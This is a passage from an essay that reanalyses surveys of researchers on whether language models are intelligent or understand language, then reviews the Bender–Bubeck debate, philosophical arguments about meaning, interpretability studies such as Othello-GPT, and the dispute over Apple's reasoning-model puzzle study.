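This agreement is real but easy to overrate. Respondents could tick one criterion without giving up another, and the percentages for the ten criteria add up to 661, so the average respondent ticked between six and seven. One respondent, who objected to the notion of intelligence because of its origins in eugenics and racism, complained that the form did not allow an empty answer and ticked some boxes "under duress". Generalization and adaptability are also nearly the same idea, and people who ticked one tended to tick the other (a correlation of 0.45, the highest for any pair). Some fields had only a handful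 of respondents, so the survey could have missed a sizeable difference between fields.

### Whether current systems are intelligent

Respondents then said whether they agreed that current systems based on large language models are intelligent. About 3% strongly agreed, 27% agreed, 40% disagreed and 31% strongly disagreed. When asked which animals and machines on a list were intelligent, fewer respondents chose chatbots such as ChatGPT than chose ants, but more chose chatbots than amoebas.

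Answers to this question differed by field (Cramér's V = 0.270, p = 0.001). If field made no difference, differences this large would arise by chance in about one in a thousand surveys. Højer and colleagues give approximate figures for five of the fields. Computational social science uses computational methods to study society, and human-computer interaction studies how people use computers.

| Field | Intelligent | Not intelligent |
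|---|---|---|
| Human-computer interaction (8 people) | 60% | 40% |
| Cognitive science | 45% | 55% |
| Computational social science | 45% | 55% |
| All respondents | 29% | 71% |
| "AI" | 27% | 73% |
| Computational linguistics | 14% | 86% |

Højer and colleagues name computational linguistics and "AI" as the most sceptical fields. But researchers who gave their field as AI were only two percentage points more sceptical than the whole sample, so computational linguists are the unusual group. If no other field exceeded 73%, NLP researchers were at least 13 points less sceptical than computational linguists, although the two groups share a professional association and publish in the same places.

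The 60% for human-computer interaction should carry almost no weight, because only eight people in that field answered. The figure presumably comes from five out of eight, which is 62.5%. If one of those five had disagreed, the field would have been evenly split, and if two had, it would have had a sceptical majority like most of the others. Even if only 30% of all researchers in human-computer interaction thought current systems are intelligent, a random eight of them would include five or more who think so about 6% of the time. The form offered fifteen fields, and several drew few people, so one odd result like this is unsurprising.

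Knowing a respondent's field also does little to help predict their answer. Guessing "not intelligent" for every respondent would be right 71% of the time. Using field would change the guess only for human-computer interaction, since most people in every other field said no, and would add two correct guesses out of 300. Cognitive scientists were about three times as likely as computational linguists to call the systems intelligent, but most cognitive scientists still said no.

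If researchers agree on the criteria for intelligence but disagree about whether current systems meet them, their dispute may be factual, or they may understand the criteria differently. They could settle a factual dispute by finding out whether the systems generalize, adapt and reason. Between 54% and 59% of respondents said that current systems lack each of these abilities. However, 62% thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately, and only 37% supported the most popular kind of test, which checks how a system copes with material unlike its training data. Two people who both tick "generalization" may also mean different things by it, such as answering an unseen exam question or coping with an unfamiliar kitchen, and their disagreement about ChatGPT would then be about the meaning of "generalization" rather than of "intelligence".

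The yes-or-no format may have added to the disagreement. Several respondents objected that intelligence is a matter of degree. One wrote that language models surpass all earlier systems in breadth of knowledge and language comprehension, but that no threshold separates the intelligent from the unintelligent. People with that view had to invent a threshold to answer, and two of them could invent different thresholds even if they agreed about everything a system can do.

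### Discipline beside the other predictors

Højer and colleagues tested career stage and research goals as well as field. Field has the highest V of the four associations in the table below, but the comparison is unfair because V tends to be higher when there are more categories. Even if field were unrelated to opinion, some fields would look keener than others by chance, and every such difference would raise V. With *n* people, and *k* categories in whichever variable has more, V² averages about (*k* − 1)/*n* by chance alone.

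With fifteen fields and 300 people, the chance value of V² is 14/300, which gives a V of about 0.22. For a research goal, which people either ticked or did not, the larger number of categories is four, the number of possible answers about intelligence, so the chance value of V is only 0.10. Subtracting the chance part from V² and taking the square root gives a fairer comparison.

| Predictor | V as reported | V expected by chance | V after the correction |
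|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 0.270 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Career stage | 0.164 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Goal: creating intelligent technology | 0.208 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Goal: documenting or criticising technology's interaction with society | 0.248 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

The correction assumes that Højer and colleagues kept all fifteen fields and seven career stages separate. If they merged the fields into ten groups, the corrected figure for field would be 0.21. Either way, all four associations are weak, and the one for field is not clearly stronger than the one for what people are trying to achieve in their work.

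The 16% of respondents who aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely than others to call current systems intelligent, while the 22% who aimed to study technology's interaction with society were more likely to disagree strongly. Højer and colleagues contrast the first group with the respondents who named AI as their field, who were slightly more sceptical than average. Evidently, people can work in AI without wanting to build an intelligent machine or believing that one exists.

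Career stage has the weakest statistical support of the four predictors (p = 0.033, in a study that made many such comparisons), but the percentages differ widely. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs considered current systems intelligent, compared with 23% of senior researchers. These figures are consistent with the overall 30% if students and postdocs made up roughly a fifth to a quarter of the sample, assuming everyone else answered as the senior researchers did. The required share is 21% (7/33) if the early-career group were all students and 28% (7/25) if they were all postdocs.

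The published percentages are therefore consistent with each other if about a quarter of respondents were students or postdocs. If the sample had included equal numbers of early-career and senior researchers, about 38% would have called the systems intelligent, even with no change in either group's views.

Knowing whether someone was a student would also improve guesses about individual answers more than knowing their field, but the gain would be small. Students made up at most about 21% of the sample on the same assumption, and 56% of them said yes. Switching the guess to "intelligent" for students would therefore raise the success rate by no more than two or three percentage points.

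Højer and colleagues, like the organisers in 2022, examined each characteristic separately, so some of the apparent effect of discipline may be an effect of career stage. Separating the two would require comparing people at the same career stage in different fields, but the 303 respondents were spread over fifteen fields, so many of those groups would contain only two or three people.

### Which way the influence might run

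People who want to build intelligent technology may see intelligence in it because they have invested years in it, or because they work closely with the systems and notice what others miss. But they could also have held the belief before they started the work, since few people devote a career to something they think is impossible.

The link could also come from the wording of the survey option, "Creating technology that qualifies for my notion of 'intelligence'". A researcher who thinks that intelligence requires consciousness is unlikely to choose that goal or to think that ChatGPT qualifies. Højer and colleagues found no significant differences between the criteria that people with different goals selected. This counts against the explanation but does not rule it out, because the survey recorded which criteria people use, not how strictly they apply them.

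A similar uncertainty applies to people who study technology and society. Their work may show them the systems' failures, but people who already distrust the industry's claims are also more likely to choose that work.

A researcher's discipline may reflect their opinions as well as shape them. Discipline is often treated as a cause because training comes before opinion, and a degree in linguistics does teach particular ideas about what language is. But people also choose their degrees, and the respondents chose their own labels. A researcher who builds translation systems could reasonably tick NLP, computational linguistics, machine learning or AI. Someone who thinks language models are poor models of language may prefer to be called a computational linguist for that reason.

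When asked whether future systems based on similar technology would be intelligent, 40% of respondents agreed. Neither field nor career stage significantly predicted these answers, but the goals of creating intelligent technology (V = 0.216) and studying its interaction with society (V = 0.187) still did. One possible explanation is that people's goals reflect a general outlook on the technology, while field and career stage have more to do with their experience of current systems. The evidence for this is thin, partly because the question began with the words "If current LLM-based systems do not satisfy your criteria", which made it unclear how respondents who thought current systems intelligent should answer. Surveying the same people before they chose a field and again some years later would provide stronger evidence.

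### Why the 36% does not show a fall in scepticism

Respondents also ticked the criteria they thought current systems lack, and 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues were surprised that the figure was so low, given how many respondents came from NLP and computational linguistics, and took it as a sign of change since the even split of 2022. But the 13-point difference between this figure and the 49% who disagreed in 2022 does not represent a drop over those two and a half years.

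The 49% ruled out understanding in every possible text-only model, while the 36% were describing systems such as ChatGPT as they were in late 2024. By then ChatGPT had learned from images as well as text, so someone who disagreed in 2022 because text alone provides no grounding could leave the box empty without having changed their mind. The 2022 statement about models that learn from images and other sources is arguably a closer match, and 33% disagreed with it. Starting from that figure would turn the fall into a slight rise, from 33% to 36%, but the rise would be no more trustworthy than the fall.

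The respondents also differed, since the later group included neuroscientists, philosophers and psychologists. The 2022 percentages excluded anyone who took no side, but in the later survey an unchecked box could mean that the respondent thought the systems understand language, had no opinion, or did not want to deny it so bluntly.

The answers about embodiment suggest that empty boxes were often uninformative. ChatGPT plainly has no body, yet only 53% of respondents ticked embodiment as something current systems lack. If only 53% of those who thought the systems lacked understanding had ticked that box, the 36% who ticked it would imply a true share of 68% (36/0.53). This is only an illustration, since some people may have skipped embodiment for other reasons, such as thinking it has nothing to do with intelligence. Even so, the 64% who didn't tick understanding cannot all be assumed to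 reject the claim that current systems lack it.

The figure shows that respondents distinguished understanding from intelligence. About 71% denied that the systems are intelligent, while at most about half as many said that the systems do not understand language. Reports that use the two words interchangeably can therefore double or halve the apparent number of sceptics.

### An experiment with one term

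These surveys are hard to compare because several things changed at once, whereas an experiment can change the wording alone. Chakravorti, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Social Scientists on the Role of AI in Research*, emailed 8,000 economists, psychologists, sociologists and other social scientists at 30 American universities. Half received questions about "artificial intelligence", and the other half received the same questions about "machine learning". Neither questionnaire defined its term.

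Only 284 people, fewer than 4% of those invited, gave complete answers, so the results are weak evidence about social scientists in general. The comparison between the two versions is more reliable because similar people received each version and almost equal numbers completed them (143 for AI and 141 for machine learning).

Of those who answered about machine learning, 52% expressed high or very high acceptance of its use in research in their field, compared with 36% of those who answered about AI. They were also more likely to call it very useful (42% to 28%). However, they were less familiar with it and used it less often; 40% had never used machine learning in their research, compared with 27% of the other group who had never used AI. Differences as large as those in acceptance, usefulness and familiarity would very rarely arise by chance, but the evidence for a difference in frequency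 of use was weaker (p = 0.046).

If acceptance is treated as a simple yes or no, the difference corresponds to a V of about 0.16, practically the same as Højer and colleagues reported for career stage in the Copenhagen survey. Replacing one term with another therefore divided these academics about as much as seniority divided the Copenhagen respondents.

The follow-up interviews suggest why. Twelve of the fifteen interviewees said that "AI" made them think first of large language models. They tended to describe machine learning as a method for classification and prediction, and AI as a product that can imitate people. Respondents to the two versions were therefore judging different things, a statistical technique in one and a chatbot in the other. The experiment shows that a researcher who swaps one familiar term for another may end up measuring opinions about something else. It does not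 show that people's opinion of a single system depends on what a questionnaire calls it. Surveys on machine understanding have the same weakness, because "a model trained only on text", "current LLM-based systems" and "AI" bring different machines to mind. Nobody has yet run the corresponding experiment with "understand" and "is intelligent", or with two definitions of understanding.

In *AI as Normal Science*, the political scientist Kevin Munger, who ran the experiment, describes another of its results as the most striking. Doctoral students were more willing than professors of any rank to accept AI in their field's research, but rank made no difference to the acceptance of machine learning. The students' enthusiasm was therefore specific to the newer tools. It fits the pattern that Højer and colleagues found, though accepting a tool is not the same as considering it intelligent. Students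 also used AI more often than most professors, which might explain their opinion or follow from it. Munger warns that the exact figures will soon be out of date.

### Newer evidence on disciplines

A search found no surveys from 2025 or 2026 that asked philosophers, linguists, psychologists or neuroscientists whether language models understand language. The large PhilPapers poll of 1,785 philosophers, reported in *Survey Results*, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Millière and Buckner call their work on the philosophy of language models a survey, but they review arguments rather than count opinions.

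Recent polls of academics focus on how they use AI. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) describes an Anthropic poll of 1,260 social scientists, in which more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, which write and run programs. In *Survey Participants Needed*, Demiray (August 2026) invited linguists and engineers to join a study of what each profession's expertise contributes to language technology. That study is closer to the dispute, but it is still about the experts' role rather than what the models understand.

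The most direct recent evidence on discipline comes from *Visions of Disciplinary and Education Futures with Generative AI*, for which Solyst, Ko and Shapiro interviewed 17 scholars at one American university. The scholars, in subjects from chemistry to drama, discussed what generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) means for their work. The researchers sorted the answers into five attitudes, from resistance to a belief that the technology will transform the subject, and found no clear match between attitude and discipline. Most disciplines had only one representative, so the study could not separate a field's outlook from an individual's. The interviews do show how a person's training enters into the argument.

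The linguist, for example, objected that language models only model how word forms are distributed in text, whereas meaning depends on the people who speak and listen. This argument about grounding comes from her discipline. A classicist dismissed the systems because they do not think and because they write worse than a professional. The second reason concerns performance, so a better system could overturn it.

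Some interviewees held several attitudes at once. A design scholar complained that language models flatten hundreds of years of material into a single snapshot and hide where it came from, but also called them a powerful new kind of archive that could help people find things they weren't looking for. Solyst and colleagues conclude that scholars weigh their discipline's commitments about knowledge against practical benefits, and that people with the same training can weigh them differently. A questionnaire that recorded only field and agreement would capture none of this, nor would it show how quickly an opinion can change. The chemist in the study said they would have called the tools garbage a year earlier, but had changed position completely as the tools improved.

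## The 2025 public debate between Emily Bender and Sébastien Bubeck

The linguist whom Solyst and colleagues interviewed objected that language models capture only the distribution of word forms in text. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, has made the best-known argument of this kind. On 25 March 2025, she defended her view in a debate with Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who trained as a mathematician, at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. The question was "Do LLMs Really Understand?" (LLMs are large language models).

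In 2021 Bender and her co-authors had called language models "stochastic parrots", systems that string words together by probability, without regard to meaning. Bubeck was the lead author of a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's GPT-4. In its announcement, *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025), the museum asked the audience to choose between parrots and sparks. The debate shows what two well-informed people accept as evidence, but it can't show whether linguists and mathematicians generally disagree, because the museum invited one prominent person from each camp.

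### What each speaker argued

Bender said that people understand far more than the words themselves because they also draw on context and cues from the speaker. Language models learn only from the form of the words. In her view, a chatbot seems to make sense only because its readers make sense of what it writes. *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), the Computer History Museum's account of the evening, reports that she called it an extraordinary claim that language models understand, and said those who make it must supply extraordinary evidence and not hide the relevant data. Without that data, she argued, sensible answers show only how closely a system models its training text.

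Bubeck said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder" and a matter of degree. He thought a person could judge it only by talking to a system and probing how deep its answers go. He set no general standard of proof and left the judgment to users. He also suggested asking whether the chatbot helped the user understand something, instead of whether the chatbot understood it. But a chatbot could help a user understand something without understanding it itself, as a good textbook does.

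Bender and Bubeck came closest to agreeing on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare their models. Bubeck cited them as a sign of fast progress, from school mathematics to problems that no person can solve alone, but denied that they show understanding. Bender objected that any benchmark is only a selection and leaves out a "whole wide world". She added that licensing and academic exams measure what people understand, whereas a benchmark measures how well developers have built a system for a task. Bubeck agreed to some extent.

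Both also disliked the term "artificial intelligence". Bender prefers "automation", while Bubeck thinks language models are intelligent in a different way from people. Bender said that treating chatbots as if they had minds leads people into bad decisions. Bubeck called the habit "not great" and wanted a better vocabulary.

Bender's case is an argument about what a system can learn from text, while Bubeck relies on close examination of what a system does. A higher score on a standard test would therefore not have settled their disagreement.

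### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020) set out the argument behind Bender's position in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). The argument grew out of a long Twitter discussion in 2018, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, and the paper won an award at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and it learns to predict how one islander, B, replies to the other, A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

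The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A. She has picked up some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon, but the octopus has no idea what she means and can't help.

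The argument has three premises:

1. The meaning of an expression is its link to something outside language, namely what a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand an expression is to work out that intention.
2. A language model learns only from form, which for a written text is the sequence of characters.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information for any learner to work out the link.

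If all three are true, a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives. Bender and Koller define meaning mathematically as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention it can convey. For example, "Open the window!" is paired with wanting the window open. Understanding is getting from *e* to *i*, and the octopus has seen a great many expressions but none of the intentions paired with them.

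They support the premise about missing information with a second example. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but never shown a program running or its output. They admit that asking this model to run a program would be ridiculously unfair, and their point is that it would be unfair because the training data lacks the information the task requires. They also cite research on children. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. English-learning infants picked up distinctions between Mandarin speech sounds from short sessions with a person, but not from television or radio. The research on children is weaker support, since how children learn does not set a limit for a system trained on trillions of words.

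The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, or from sentences that people have labelled with the logical relations between them. The chatbots of 2025 had trained on images and on people's rankings of their answers. Those rankings carry some information about what people wanted from a reply, so the premise that a model learns only from form fits them less well than it did the models of 2020.

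Bender and Koller tried A's plea for help with the bear on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give usable advice. A defender of the argument can answer that the internet contains plenty of advice about bears, and that chatbots would still fail in a new enough situation. Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus's use of language would "eventually" diverge from that of someone who knows what the words refer to. They didn't specify when this would happen or how difficult the situation would have to be, so no particular success by a chatbot refutes their prediction.

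Some translation programs learn from separate texts in two languages, without any paired translations. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they added that it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If a critic can always reinterpret success in that way, performance alone cannot settle the dispute, and the two sides have to argue about the premises.

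### Meaning as a role among concepts

In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the DeepMind researcher Felix Hill reject the premise that meaning depends on a link to something outside language. They use the example of a postage stamp. A country could have stamps made of glass, stamps too small to see or stamps that exist only online, and people would recognise them all as stamps. Nobody has learned the term by surveying everything it could refer to. People know, roughly, that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, a word's meaning is its *conceptual role*, the way its concept connects with others, as "stamp" does with payment, letter and delivery.

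This makes it possible to learn a good deal of meaning from text. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner can infer the connections between those concepts from the writing, much as physicists can infer gravity from the moon's movements. Piantadosi and Hill claim only that models capture part of human meaning. The octopus has part of the role of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like.

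Piantadosi and Hill point out that "justice" and "king of San Francisco" mean something without referring to any object. These examples weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than Piantadosi and Hill suggest, because Bender and Koller define meaning by intentions, not objects, and expressly allow intentions about abstract or imaginary worlds. The real disagreement is over whether a model has intentions. Piantadosi and Hill think it does in one sense, because its words come from internal states that stand in the right relations to one another.

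In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), the philosophers Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye deny that such relations are enough. They consider the word "and", the most favourable case for conceptual role. A sentence of the form "A and B" is true only if both parts are true. An AND gate, an electronic component, follows the same pattern, outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. But the 1 might stand for "true", "bright" or "high voltage", and the pattern does not determine which. Likewise, a perfect map of the relations between "coconut", "rope" and other words might fit something other than coconuts and ropes.

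A large, irregular map presumably fits fewer things than a four-row table. Piantadosi and Hill cite evidence that models trained on text recover much of the structure of colours, and that models can align their own structure with the real one after a few examples of what words refer to. Someone still had to provide those examples, so the objection still holds. But if a few examples are enough, the model had already learned most of what it needed from text.

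### Words with a history

The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen also dispute Bender and Koller's description of a model's training text as mere form. They argue that its words come with histories, the same chains of speakers that let a child talk about zebras. They begin by comparing two cases. In one, ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. In the other, a student called Luke, who has read one inaccurate sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, sends the same words in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Kurt Gödel who proved that arithmetic is incomplete.

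In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that when Luke says "Peano", he refers to Peano because he got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. His knowledge can't explain this, because his only substantial belief about Peano is really true of Gödel. A language model gets its words from the same community, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether that makes the model a member of it.

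They also imagine someone called Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as the only contact with the world. If Izzy came to use the screen competently and typed "Get me out of here!", most people would take the words in their ordinary sense. The comparison helps their case against the premise that form cuts a learner off from the world. But Izzy is a person, with wants and a body, and many readers will think this is why the words mean something.

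Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, it doesn't follow that language models understand. Their claim is about whether the words in a model's output refer to things, and a person can refer to something while knowing almost nothing about it, as Luke does with Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen themselves note that Bender and Koller were mainly asking a different question, whether a model can *learn* what words mean.

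Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that borrowing a word requires intending to borrow it. They quote the philosopher Saul Kripke, who pointed out that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Intentions also settle what ambiguous words mean. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, she means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which she has in mind. They argue that a language model has nothing in mind, so the word "bat" in its sentence doesn't mean either one.

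Some of their reasons for denying that models have intentions are weak. They say that a model has only one internal code for the name "Muhammad", so when it tells a customer of that name his credit score, the name may refer to a famous boxer. But a transformer only starts with one code, which its attention mechanism then adjusts to fit the context, so the model can treat the customer and the boxer differently. It is harder to say whether anything in that process counts as an intention. Mandelkern and Linzen think that referring to someone may require only a slight intention, and they warn against demanding more of a machine than of a child who uses names correctly but can't explain how.

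People in the same discipline take different sides in this argument. Bender and Linzen both work in linguistics departments but disagree about how important grounding is. Mandelkern, Hattiangadi and Schoubye are all philosophers who accept much of Kripke's account of names, but they draw different conclusions from it about machines.

### Looking inside the models

Other researchers test the premise that form carries too little information. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Ellie Pavlick's argument that thought experiments alone can't settle the matter and that researchers should check whether models have the internal structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

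Othello-GPT is the clearest case. In an experiment published in 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million randomly generated games. Each game was a list of squares, and nothing in the data described a board. About 1 in 10,000 of the trained model's moves was illegal. The researchers also trained a smaller network, called a probe, to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the model's internal activity. The probe's error rate was 1.7%, compared with about 26% when they used an untrained model.

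Next they altered the model's internal activity to change one square, and compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. They did this for 1,000 positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 that cannot. Altering the activity reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on the possible boards and from 2.59 to 0.06 on the impossible ones. The results on the impossible boards matter most because the model can't have memorised moves for positions that never occur.

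Beckmann and Queloz report that in 2025 Yuan and Søgaard (Søgaard also co-authored the WikiData study) repeated the experiments with larger and more recent language models. The models differed in design but developed strikingly similar internal representations of the board.

As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, altering the model's internals matters more than reading them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers sometimes treat a reading as proof of what an alteration would show. According to *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of how models reason about chess, even an alteration is weak evidence if researchers try only one kind, because the result may come from a side effect.

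Millière and Buckner report similar evidence for language itself. When researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's internal activity, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects, which shows that it had been using that information.

These experiments refute the claim that a system trained on strings can learn only which strings tend to follow which. Bender and Koller's claim was weaker. They accepted that models might learn grammatical structure and similarities between words from form alone, but argued that such internal states are not meanings because nothing ties them to the world. Othello-GPT's board fits that description, since it works as a board inside the model but nothing connects it to black and white discs on a table. The experiment is good evidence for an inner model but provides little evidence about grounding. Someone who thinks that meaning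 requires a link to the world can therefore accept all its results and remain sceptical, though it will impress those who think that meaning is conceptual role.

### Bubeck's evidence from GPT-4

Bubeck argued the other side in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper he wrote with thirteen colleagues at Microsoft. They tested an early version of GPT-4 before its release. They worried that the standard benchmarks might be in its training data, so they invented unusual tasks and asked follow-up questions.

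In one, they asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams. GPT-4's drawing was crude but recognisable. When the researchers removed the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, it placed the horn on the head. In another, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The model suggested arranging the eggs in three rows of three on top of the book to support the laptop.

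Follow-up questions are a sensible way to expose a memorised answer. Someone who had copied out code for drawing a unicorn without knowing which lines drew the horn could not have repaired it. The method also doesn't require a definition of understanding, since it only shows what the system can do.

The weakness is the choice of examples. If a model can manage only 30% of such requests, researchers who try 50 will still collect about 15 successes, enough to fill an impressive chapter. Readers need to know how many attempts failed and whether the researchers chose the tasks before seeing the answers. Readers also could not check whether the tasks were new to GPT-4, because OpenAI had not disclosed its training data, and Bubeck and his colleagues did not have the full details themselves.

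An anonymous viewer raised the same objection in an online discussion of the debate, also titled *The Great Chatbot Debate* (2025). The viewer complained that Bubeck's reasoning amounted to trying a question, being "pretty sure" that it wasn't in the training data, and concluding from a good answer that the model understood. The viewer also recalled a story Bender had told, which illustrates that any collection of examples, however large, leaves out most of the world. In the story, Grover from *Sesame Street* visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world, sees many things, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

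Bender's story is also a problem for sceptics who collect failures, because one bad answer, such as GPT-2's reply about the bear, is weak evidence of how that model will handle the next question or how the next model will perform. As the viewer noted, GPT-2 might have succeeded with slightly different wording.

Millière and Buckner say that language models demonstrably write things that do not appear in their training text, so they are not just looking up answers. The open question is how well they handle tasks unlike their training. Researchers can get better evidence on this by controlling what a model is trained on. In a 2025 experiment that Millière and Buckner describe, models trained only on sentences in which the subject stands next to the verb still chose the right verb form when many words came between the two. The experiment meets Bender's demand for open data, though it tested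 grammar in small models, not the chatbots that people use. Another approach is to ask models to prove theorems that have never been proved, since there is no existing proof to copy.

### The dispute without the word "understand"

Part of this dispute disappears under Chalmers's test, because Bender and Bubeck use "understanding" differently. Bender means getting from words to what a speaker intends, by way of a link to the world. Bubeck means something like a degree of ability that holds up under questioning. A chatbot could have a great deal of understanding in Bubeck's sense and none in Bender's.

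Another viewer in the online discussion recalled that Bender seemed willing to say that home assistants understand. If the recollection is right, her use of the word fits her definition well and does not depend on how capable a system is. A device that switches on a lamp when it hears "turn on the light" connects words to something outside language, although it can do far less than ChatGPT.

Without the word, the two would still disagree about several things:

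- **How far to trust the output.** In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, Bender said that when the output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared asking a model to asking a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Bubeck sees a system that can work on very hard mathematics.
- **What evidence counts.** Bender wants the training data opened before anyone credits the system with more than imitation. Bubeck accepts extended questioning by a user.
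- **Where the technology is going.** Bubeck finds artificial general intelligence plausible. Bender objects to people who take its arrival for granted.
- **What people should do.** Bender wants schools, hospitals and courts to refuse synthetic text, which she considers worse than nothing. Bubeck advises people to try the tools and decide for themselves whether they are useful.

The disagreement about trust may be partly about what "by chance" means. If it means that the answer has no connection with the question, the claim that models are right by chance is false, because a random toy would not explain puns or solve equations. If it means that nothing in training a model to predict text aims at truth, the claim may be correct, and a model could still be right most of the time. Counting correct answers can settle the first reading, but people would still disagree about what schools and hospitals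 should do, because that also depends on how much harm errors do and what the alternative is.

### What an audience vote can measure

The Computer History Museum invited the audience to vote on the winner of the debate. It does not appear to have published a tally, and its account of the evening does not include a result.

An audience vote on who won would have been weak evidence of expert opinion and no evidence of whether language models understand. The event was free and open to anyone, so the voters would have selected themselves. Their votes would also have mixed what they believed when they arrived with how well they thought each person spoke. If 60% of the audience had arrived agreeing with Bender, and everyone had voted for their own side, she would have won by 60 to 40 without persuading anyone. There was also no single audience, since the museum streamed the debate on YouTube and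 the University of Adelaide's *AI on the Ground* (2025) advertised a watch party in Australia.

Voting before and after a debate is more informative. At another debate about AI, described in The Free Press' *Watch a Free Press Debate on AI*, 68% of the live audience voted for AI optimism at the start. Suppose that in such a room of 200 people, support fell from 136 to 120 by the end. The optimists would still have a 60% majority, but the pessimists would have gained 16 people. This change is a rough measure of persuasion. The totals would be the same if 16 people switched to pessimism, or if 40 did and 24 switched to optimism, and the organisers could distinguish these cases only by matching each person's two ballots. Some people may also vote against their own side at the start to make it appear to gain support later.

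## The dispute over whether reasoning models reason

*Reasoning models* are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reported that the accuracy of these models collapses once a puzzle passes a certain size. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, wrote about the paper in *The Guardian* under the headline "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". Others replied within days that the test was faulty.

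### A test made of puzzles

Like Bubeck's team, Shojaee and colleagues worried that models had been trained on the usual test problems. They saw a hint of this in results from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, as they would if the 2024 problems had been in their training data. The researchers therefore used four puzzles that they could enlarge step by step without changing the rules, and wrote simulators to check every move.

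The best known of the four is Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the smaller *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

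In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces change places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

The researchers compared two reasoning models with near-identical standard versions (Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3), taking 25 attempts at each size. They found three ranges of difficulty:

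- On small puzzles, the standard versions did as well or better and wrote less. The reasoning versions often found the solution early, then went on exploring wrong ones.
- On medium puzzles, the reasoning versions were ahead.
- On large puzzles, both fell to zero. In Tower of Hanoi this happened at around eight disks.

Two further results seemed to point to a problem beyond a lack of skill. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of room left. And when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point, though following a method should be easier than devising one. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lack "generalizable reasoning capabilities beyond certain complexity thresholds".

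The experiment had no human comparison group. Many people would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without pencil and paper, and few observers would conclude from this that those people can't reason.

### The objections and the replies

The best-known reply is a short comment, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). According to its acknowledgements, the language model Claude Opus did most of the writing. The comment makes three main objections.

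The first objection is about the length of the answer. Lawsen assumes ten tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the solution for twelve disks (about 41,000 tokens) but not for thirteen (about 82,000). Failures above twelve disks therefore show nothing about reasoning, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes from a revised version of their paper. But the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut the list short by choice. One model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't be the whole explanation, because with eight disks the models typically made an illegal or wrong move at around move 40, which is a different failure from leaving the list unfinished.

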